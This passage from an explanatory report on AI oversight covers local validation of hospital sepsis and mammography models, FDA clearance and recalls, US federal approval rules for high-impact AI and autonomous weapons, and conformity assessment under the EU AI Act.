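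The sites still differed a good deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. At that detection rate, the share of correct alerts ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Although the model now caught more cases, Michigan's doctors still faced about seven false alarms for each correct one.

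Even the 60% figure overstates the model's performance, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. They did so because the new version is unreliable in that hour unless staff have already run one. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. A hospital could improve that figure by drawing blood sooner, without changing the software.

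Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues had the model score 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 and hid the results from clinicians. This kind of silent test shows how a model performs on live data without putting patients at risk. It also keeps alerts from influencing what doctors do, which would distort the results.

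The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The choice of patients affected the AUC more than the choice of definition. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily tell most of those people from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75.

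Both studies show that the new version ranks patients much better than the first, but neither was designed to measure whether it saves lives. According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second.

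### How many hospitals test their models

The newest national figures on testing come from a 2024 American Hospital Association survey analysed by ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% said they evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Fewer said they evaluated all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, but these shares had risen from 63% and 44% in 2023.

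These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. About half of those invited took part, and they described their own work, so a thorough study like Mass General Brigham's and a quick look at a few dozen records could both count as an evaluation. A further 15% did not know whether their hospital evaluated accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it evaluated bias. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test.

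The survey also found that 79% of hospitals monitored or evaluated models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most models. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, by contrast, says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Both could be true if hospitals monitor their models but rarely repeat the full test.

Many hospitals have since adopted generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, mostly to write notes from recordings of appointments, and 69% used predictive AI. The study did not examine testing, and the 2024 figures on accuracy and bias cover only predictive models, so neither source shows how many hospitals check whether an AI-written note matches what the patient said.

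### What the FDA checks and what it leaves to hospitals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps diagnose or treat patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). Under this route, the developer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The developer does not have to test the device on new patients, so tests on stored scans or records may be enough. The FDA requires stronger evidence for the riskiest devices, which need full premarket approval.

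Some hospital software never goes through FDA review. A 2016 law excludes certain decision-support tools from the definition of a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and do not have to rely on it. The FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

When the FDA clears a device, it judges the product for a stated use. The hospital decides whether to test it on local patients, which score should trigger an alert, who receives the alert and when to switch the device off. The four sepsis sites showed that these choices can affect patients as much as the model's design does.

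AI also changes after clearance, and a significant change to a device would normally need a new FDA review. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the developer intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
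- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the developer will control the risks

Suppose a company sells AI that reads mammograms and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow it to retrain the model each year on images from those scanners. The protocol would name the test images and might require the new version to find at least as many cancers as the old one, with no more false alarms. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise, the company has to keep the old version. A change outside the plan, such as reading ultrasound images as well, would need a new review.

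The plans let developers quickly fix a model whose performance is declining, but make them commit to a pass mark before they see the results. Hospitals still need to run their own tests, because a version that passes on the developer's images may behave differently on local ones. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography system on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. A clinic that sends every top-scoring image to a second radiologist would also have to check whether the update changed how many healthy women received that score.

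In Britain, researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 National Health Service sites without letting it affect care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live images differed enough from the earlier test data that the team had to reset the threshold. A hospital can catch such problems by running each new version on a few months of recent cases before switching to it, but only if the developer tells the hospital about the change in advance.

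### Recalls and earlier clinical testing

Lee and colleagues studied 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA and found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. This is consistent with validation preventing harm. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

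*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

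One possible reason is that different kinds of device carry different risks. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. If the combined products also had fewer clinical studies, recalls caused by equipment faults would look like a result of the missing studies in the raw comparison. The two papers are also not fully independent, because both used devices from the same FDA list.

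Recalls are a rough measure of harm because they require someone to notice a fault and trace it to the device. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, though large companies may also have more customers to notice faults. A model that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases may never lead to a recall, because doctors have no obvious way to notice missing alerts.

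The two studies make it likely that devices with clinical evidence are safer, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to the testing. Developers who pay for a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

Researchers can avoid that problem by assigning patients at random to care with or without AI. Sweden's MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women who came for breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, AI scored each mammogram, marked suspicious areas and assigned the mammogram to one radiologist or two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results.

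The main measure was interval cancer, cancer diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Interval cancers give a better idea of what a screening programme missed than its detection rate does, because a programme can raise that rate by finding tiny tumours that would never have caused trouble.

HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, this comes to roughly 82 cases against 93. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily produce a gap of 11 cases. The trial met its aim of showing that screening with AI was no worse than standard screening by more than a small margin set in advance, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

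Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. An earlier analysis found that AI had cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, ecancer reports. A planned safety check on the first 80,033 women found no fall in cancer detection.

The trial tested the AI in use, including how radiologists responded to it, whereas the Michigan study tested only the scores. The trial used version 1.7 of the AI product Transpara, the older of the two versions in the Norwegian comparison. The full results came almost five years after the first patient enrolled, and by then a hospital might be buying a version that the trial never tested.

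### Staged approval

A regulator could instead let patients use an AI system from the start and relax human review in stages. Suppose a state allows a company's AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

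This is a sensible way to start with a low-risk treatment. The first patients have the most protection, and the company gets real evidence much sooner than it would from a trial. But the samples are small, so even if the AI made no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, that upper limit falls to 0.6%, which may be low enough for acne cream but not for a blood thinner.

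The decision to loosen review should depend on how often the physician changes the AI's prescriptions, as well as on the number of patients. If the physician had to change 15 of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI should stay in the first stage. The physician's approval is weaker evidence if they see the AI's choice before making their own, because people tend to accept a reasonable-looking suggestion. If the physician chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, comparing the two choices would give a better measure of how often the physician and the AI disagree.

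Even then, the state could not tell whether patients did better or worse than they would have with an ordinary appointment, because the stages include no comparison group. The Swedish trial allowed that kind of comparison, but its design did not provide closer supervision for the first women to enrol.

### Cost and delay

Local validation needs data specialists, and many hospitals have few or none. Black Book Research asked 182 hospital leaders what share of their 2026 budgets for IT quality or safety would go to AI governance and safety (reported in Advisory Board, 2025). The median was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. Yet 80% of the leaders said that without formal governance it was hard to verify vendors' claims about their AI.

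Small hospitals also have too few patients for a precise test. The critical access hospitals in Mass General Brigham's study, which are small and usually rural, had a combined 102 sepsis cases in more than five months. With 50 cases, a hospital that measured a sensitivity of 60% could conclude only that the true figure was probably between 46% and 74%. To narrow that range, it would have to pool its results with similar hospitals or collect data for years. Pooling is also risky because results varied widely among the nine hospitals in one network.

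Delay can harm patients too. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in deaths, so holding back a good model for six months could lead to deaths it would have prevented. Waiting for a perfect test would have left the four health systems that tested Epic's second version using the first, which was worse. They already relied on the first version for alerts, and Wong and colleagues explain that the health systems could not run both versions silently without taking those alerts away from staff.

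That argument is much weaker for a hospital that has no model yet and does not know whether the new one works. A silent test takes a few months and some staff time, and it could have kept many hospitals from using the first Epic model. The vendor could reduce that work by building the test into its software, so that each hospital receives its own figures for missed cases and false alarms before it turns the alerts on.

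Outside pressure to do this is growing but still mild. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI that covers monitoring and validating safety performance. The certification is voluntary (HIT Consultant, 2026). Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the developer supplies confirming data. Patients would get a promising device early, and the developer would have to pay for the evidence to keep selling it.

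## Executive approval in the US government

US federal agencies use AI to help review breast exams, check travellers' identities and look for fraud in loan programmes. Most of this use falls under M-25-21, a memorandum that defines "high-impact" AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued it in April 2025, replacing a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. The White House (2025) released it together with a second memorandum on how agencies buy AI. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and its rules for high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

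The memorandum was still in use in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applied it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. On 29 September the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. The vice president spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). That policy concerns companies, whereas M-25-21 governs agencies' own use of AI, so it gives no reason to think the memorandum has lapsed. It is unclear whether the order will lead OMB to revise the memorandum.

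### From impact assessment to signature

When an AI system meets the memorandum's "principal basis" test for high impact, agencies must follow seven minimum practices: test the system before launch, write an impact assessment, monitor the system for harm, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code can test the system by sending it queries. It can also give the vendor test data and ask for the results, but this method is weaker because the vendor runs the test.

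The approval comes at the end of the impact assessment. Staff first write down the system's purpose and compare its expected benefit with the existing process. They also describe the data, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the document and notes any gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the person who will accept the risk, who then signs.

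This is a weak form of executive approval, because the reviewer can raise concerns but cannot stop the launch, and the person who signs need not be an executive. The Executive Office of the President tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". This is sensible because a manager who runs a programme usually knows more about it than a deputy secretary does, but that manager may also have asked for the tool.

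The 2024 memorandum placed the review higher up, with the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board, as *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) notes. Chief AI officers still oversee compliance, but M-25-21 also makes them responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, so they have a reason to favor approval.

### Waivers, pilots and reclassification

An agency can use AI without completing every minimum practice in three main ways:

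| Route | Who decides | Grounds | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Following the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations | Report to OMB within 30 days, yearly renewal and a public summary; the other practices still apply |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer, who certifies it | The project is limited in scale and duration | Central tracking; people can opt out where possible; the practices apply "where practicable" |
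| Decision that a listed use is not high-impact | "An appropriate agency official" | The use does not meet the definition | Written notice to the chief AI officer and a public summary; none of the practices apply |

The 2024 memorandum already allowed waivers for an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, though Langevin considers the waiver standard in M-25-21 looser. The pilot exemption is a more important change, because M-25-21 does not define "limited" scale or duration.

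The third route, reclassifying the system as not high-impact, is the easiest for the agency and has the largest effect. It removes all seven practices at once, needs a less senior decision-maker and does not have to be renewed. A waiver releases a system only from particular practices, and the chief AI officer has to put their name to it every year. An agency that wants to avoid the independent review therefore has little reason to ask for a waiver if it can plausibly argue that the system is not high-impact.

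### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to document that their high-impact uses met the minimum practices, and they had to safely stop any use that did not. Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses and update them at least annually. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the 2025 inventories listed 445 high-impact uses, and more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

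A news site that covers federal technology then asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results:

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Completed nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
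| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed the independent review as incomplete |
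| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services (HHS), Homeland Security (DHS) | Published no updated inventory |

VA's four changes may show that the deadline worked as intended, although VA did not say whether those systems had failed a particular practice. The completed fields for the other 90 systems are weaker evidence, because they don't show how well anyone tested the systems or whether a reviewer's concerns led to any changes.

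NASA's case is harder to reconcile with the rule. An agency that had not finished the independent review should have stopped using the system or obtained a waiver. M-25-21 specifies no penalty for continuing to use it, and OMB enforces the memo mainly by asking for reports.

FedScoop identified one waiver in use. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that helps staff find lessons from past work. But the department listed the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

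DHS's January inventory included Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents have used since May 2025 to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) classed the app as high-impact but had not finished its impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or established an appeal process. M-25-21 calls for an impact assessment before deployment, but the year-long deadline let agencies deploy first and complete the assessment later.

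DHS updated its inventory in July, three months late. It had filled in most of the missing entries on safeguards and retired several tools, including "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond. But according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), ICE relabelled a licence plate tool as a pilot, although DHS reported that it had been operating since September 2025. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reclassified a tool for checking travellers' identities as not high-impact. Neither agency gave a reason, and both deleted the entries on the tools' safeguards.

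### The argument over "principal basis"

Federal agencies decided that 110 AI uses presumed to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. DHS accounted for 46 of these in its January inventory. The usual reason was that the AI supported a decision but was not a principal basis for it.

Some of these decisions look reasonable. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant, and most of its output will not decide anyone's rights. NASA told FedScoop that human spaceflight safety standards keep most of its AI in research, and that it assessed every use before concluding that few could be high-impact. DHS downgraded a visa data tool on the grounds that it only searches existing records, which may be true.

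FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that HHS listed nearly 450 uses and classed only two as high-impact, neither of them deployed. The low share is puzzling because VA, which also does health work, classed 59% of its uses as high-impact. HHS also dropped the safety-impacting label from a tool that organises information about children separated from their parents, on the grounds that the tool only extracts data from notices and checks that they are complete.

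That defence depends on how staff use the extracted data. An extraction error may do little harm if they read every original notice, but if they rely on the data to decide which cases are urgent, a missing detail could leave a child waiting. The same question arises over ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that DHS uses to find people for immigration enforcement. DHS says that ELITE outputs only standardised addresses, but officers can use those addresses to decide which homes to visit.

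Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, suspects that some agencies read the definition opportunistically. He points out that their public justifications can be as short as two sentences. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be harder to evade, but it would catch many trivial uses, such as a search tool that helps an official find a regulation.

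Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those with the older risk labels were still high-impact under the new definition. Agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight. More than half of the downgrades relied on the "principal basis" argument. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 32 downgrades corrected overly cautious labels without access to the files.

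The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) encouraged the narrower reading in August. It advised agencies in a memo that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, review files before an offer or analyse hiring figures is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM's argument applies when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own review is then the justification for the decision.

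OPM's problem was that federal hiring takes 87 days on average and agencies were being "overly cautious" about AI, according to its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool for assessing and recommending candidates can strongly affect who gets the job, even if a person makes the final choice.

Suppose 500 people apply for a post, an AI ranks them and an official carefully reads the top 20 files. OPM's argument could hold for those 20. The other 480 applicants are rejected because of the ranking, without anyone independently reviewing their files, so the AI's output is clearly a principal basis for those decisions. An agency that relies on OPM's advice would therefore need to record how many files officials read, including those of people the AI ranked low.

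### What inspectors general found

Inspectors general, who oversee federal agencies from within, have since checked some of these classifications. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that clinical staff were using for patient care. VA had not classed them as high-impact, so the minimum practices did not apply. VA applied those practices, however, to Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that drafts medical notes from recorded visits.

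Staff were using the chatbots for much the same work. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another, the inspectors counted 79 as clinical, mostly for writing notes. VA's leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for checking the output. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes new text that can enter a patient's record.

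The inspectors cited a study in which 1.5% of sentences in AI-written clinical text contained made-up information, and 44% of those errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. They also searched VA's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. Staff had no category for reporting AI errors and no way to trace which records a chatbot had helped to write, so the lack of reports is not evidence of safety.

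VA had reported full compliance for its 90 deployed high-impact uses two months before this review came out. The compliance figures covered only the uses on VA's list, which did not include the chatbots. VA agreed to develop testing and monitoring rules for clinical chatbots, with a target date of April 2027.

USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined eight AI uses at the Department of Agriculture that seemed likely to be high-impact and found that the department had not performed or documented the required reviews. It also found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without an authorisation to operate, a separate, older form of executive approval in which a senior official accepts the security risk of a computer system. The department's own rules already required this authorisation. The inspectors blamed a decision to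 put adoption ahead of controls, and the department accepted all their recommendations.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses at the April deadline. In September its inspector general identified a pilot model, missing from the inventory, that could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed. M-25-21's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting the fraudulent use of government services, so the managers should at least have explained their decision in writing. The SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and has agreed to create one.

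Like the SBA, the Internal Revenue Service had an incomplete inventory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the list left out some AI tools. In a separate report, GAO recommended that OMB do more to address AI's privacy risks, through its guidance or by helping agencies share information.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Weapons have a much stricter approval rule. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

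Before formal development, such a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider whether the design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must also be able to keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask the operator if it cannot. The developers need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic testing.

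The second approval comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as one of the three approving officials. The officials can then review test results instead of plans. They also consider the operators' training, the controls, the protection against tampering and a full legal review. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, so much depends on how the three officials interpret "appropriate".

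Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The exemption also covers defensive systems that a person supervises, such as a ship's guns firing at incoming missiles, and some non-lethal systems that act only against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

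The directive has a similar weakness to M-25-21, because a programme office can avoid the senior review by arguing that its weapon is semi-autonomous. Suppose software recommends 60 targets in an hour and an operator approves each one in a few seconds. The office could argue that the weapon is semi-autonomous because the operator formally selects every target, even though the software largely determines which targets are selected.

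Outsiders know little about how the Defense Department uses the process because it does not routinely publish which weapons the officials have approved or refused. The defence law for 2025 required annual reports to Congress on approvals and waivers, and a 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress of any change to the directive. In February 2026, OpenAI's published agreement with the department still cited the January 2023 version of the directive. The directive's status since then is less clear.

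The directive has two advantages over M-25-21 as a form of executive approval. Officials outside the programme make the decisions, and they make the first one before the department has spent heavily on development. By the time a civilian agency has bought a system, trained its staff and prepared an impact assessment, a refusal is much more expensive.

### When accountability improves a decision

Executive approval is based on the assumption that people decide more carefully when they have to answer for the decision. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that this is true only under particular conditions. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It helps if the audience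 is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares about how they reached the decision.

People tend to move towards what an audience wants if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger showed both effects in a 1989 experiment that asked people for their views on political issues. People who expected to justify their views to an unknown audience considered more sides of the issue if they had not yet stated those views. Those who had already stated them became more rigid and produced more arguments in their own favour.

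Federal approvals often take place under the conditions that produce defensive paperwork. Agents had Mobile Fortify long before ICE finished its impact assessment, so whoever signed the assessment would have been justifying a launch that had already happened. Officials also know what their audience prefers, because M-25-21 instructs them to remove barriers to AI. One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimise bureaucratic oversight and push risk management downwards. The defence officials' first review comes at a better time, although they too may know what the secretary wants.

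In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much than those who were accountable for other parts of the task or not accountable at all. OPM's case for AI in hiring relies on officials checking the AI's work independently. They are more likely to do so if their managers judge them on the quality of their decisions than if the main target is to cut the 87-day hiring time.

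Later research complicates the advice to focus on how people decide. In 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues described a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Those held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters find out fairly soon whether they were right, while an official who approved a clinical chatbot at VA would not have found out, because the safety system had no way to record the chatbot's mistakes.

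None of these experiments involved approving an AI system, and most used tasks with much lower stakes. Still, they suggest some inexpensive changes. OMB could require the signature before an agency commits money to a launch, and it could make a chief AI officer sign every downgrade as well as every waiver. Since chief AI officers are also supposed to promote AI, inspectors general could check a random sample of the downgrades against how staff use the output. They could also count how often officials refused or restricted a system, much as the 2011 bank guidance proposed for validators.

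## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

M-25-21 binds only US federal agencies, whereas the EU's AI Act also covers private companies. Before a company sells a high-risk system in the EU, it will have to carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. EU product law has long used this procedure for goods such as toys, lifts and pacemakers, and manufacturers attach the CE mark to declare that their products comply. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the changes the EU adopted in July.

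Suppose a software company with 60 employees has built a program that ranks job applicants based on their CVs. Annex III covers recruitment, and the company cannot claim an exemption because predicting how well someone will work is a form of profiling.

### From design to CE marking

The company starts with risk management (Article 9). It lists the harms the ranking could cause in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter reading only the first ten names. It must reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control what remains, and give recruiters the information they need. The residual risk must be "acceptable", but the company itself decides whether it is.

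The data must be relevant, representative enough of the people the program will rank, and as free of errors as possible (Article 10). The company must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. If it trained the program on the decisions of managers who seldom hired people returning from parental leave, the program may have learned to mark down applicants with gaps in their CVs. Checking for bias by ethnicity or disability may require sensitive personal data. Article 4a allows the company to use such data only if other data would not be enough, and the company must strictly limit access to it and delete it afterwards.

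Before launch, the company has to test the program against measures and thresholds that it set in advance. The Act gives no numbers. Suppose the company decides that the program must shortlist suitable women and suitable men at rates no more than 3 percentage points apart. It tests 200 of each, and the program shortlists 60% of the men and 52% of the women. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

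The measured gap is 8 points, so the program fails, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 18. If the measured gap had been 2 points, the program would have passed, although the true gap could still have been nearly 12. The company would need about 2,100 suitable applicants of each sex to measure the gap to within 3 points. The Act sets no minimum sample, so a program can pass a small test by luck.

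Article 15 requires the program to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to resist manipulation, such as commands hidden in a CV. The company must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 14, recruiters must be able to understand the program's limits, overrule it and stop it.

The program must also keep automatic logs (Article 12), and the company must store any logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19). If an applicant complains after eight months, the records of the ranking may already have been deleted, unless another law required the company to keep them longer.

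The technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) must include the main design choices, the origin of the data, and test reports that the responsible staff have signed and dated. The provider also needs a quality management system (Article 17) that sets out written procedures for design, testing, handling data, managing changes and reporting incidents, and states who is responsible for what.

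Under Annex VI, the company carries out a short conformity assessment without outside involvement. It checks that its quality system meets Article 17, that the documentation shows the program meets the requirements, and that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. A representative then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which the company issues under its "sole responsibility" (Article 47 and Annex V). This resembles executive approval, but the signer declares only that the program complies with the law and does not state whether its remaining risk is worth taking.

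Finally, the company adds a digital CE mark (Article 48) and registers itself and the program in an EU database (Article 49). It can then sell the program. It must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but does not have to send it to anyone before launch.

### When an outside body must take part

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products under EU law. Whether a developer needs one depends on the kind of system:

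| System | Who assesses it | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The developer | Article 43(2), Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in point 1, if the developer fully applies official standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | Article 43(1) | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems in point 1 | A notified body | Article 43(1), Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
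| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | Article 43(3) | 2 August 2028 |

The biometric systems in point 1 identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisor replaces the notified body.

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the developer's quality system and technical documentation. It can see the training and test data where it needs to and ask for more tests, and it must run its own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory. It gets access to the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. If the system does not comply, the notified body must refuse a certificate, and the developer cannot lawfully sell the system without one. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up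 to four years, during which the body carries out periodic audits.

The developer chooses the notified body, which gives the body a commercial reason to be lenient. The Act tries to limit this by prohibiting notified bodies from selling consultancy services that could compromise their independence, prohibiting developers from applying to two bodies at once, and requiring a body that refuses to approve a quality system to tell the others (Articles 31 and 45).

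For a medical device, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that device law already requires. A company whose AI reads mammograms would prepare one technical file and, if device law requires a notified body, have that body check the AI as well. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following official standards, but the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements.

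Under Article 46, a national supervisor can allow a system into use before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life. In an emergency, the police can use the system first and ask for permission afterwards, but if the supervisor refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

### Changes that restart the process

A developer must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" (Article 43(4)), meaning a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the invented company replaced the language model that reads CVs, it would probably have to repeat the assessment. It would certainly have to if it began selling the program as a way to choose which employees to dismiss, but not if it only changed the menu's colours.

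A hiring program that keeps learning from recruiters' choices can change without a new assessment if the company described the changes in its original documentation. The company approves its own plan for these changes, whereas the FDA has to approve a similar plan for a medical device.

A customer can also legally become the developer (Article 25). For example, if an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, and its maker did not intend it for high-risk uses, the employer has changed the chatbot's intended purpose. It then takes on all the developer's duties, including the conformity assessment. The employer could therefore be responsible for testing a model without having seen the training data. The chatbot's maker normally has to help by supplying documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk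 system.

### What the employer must do

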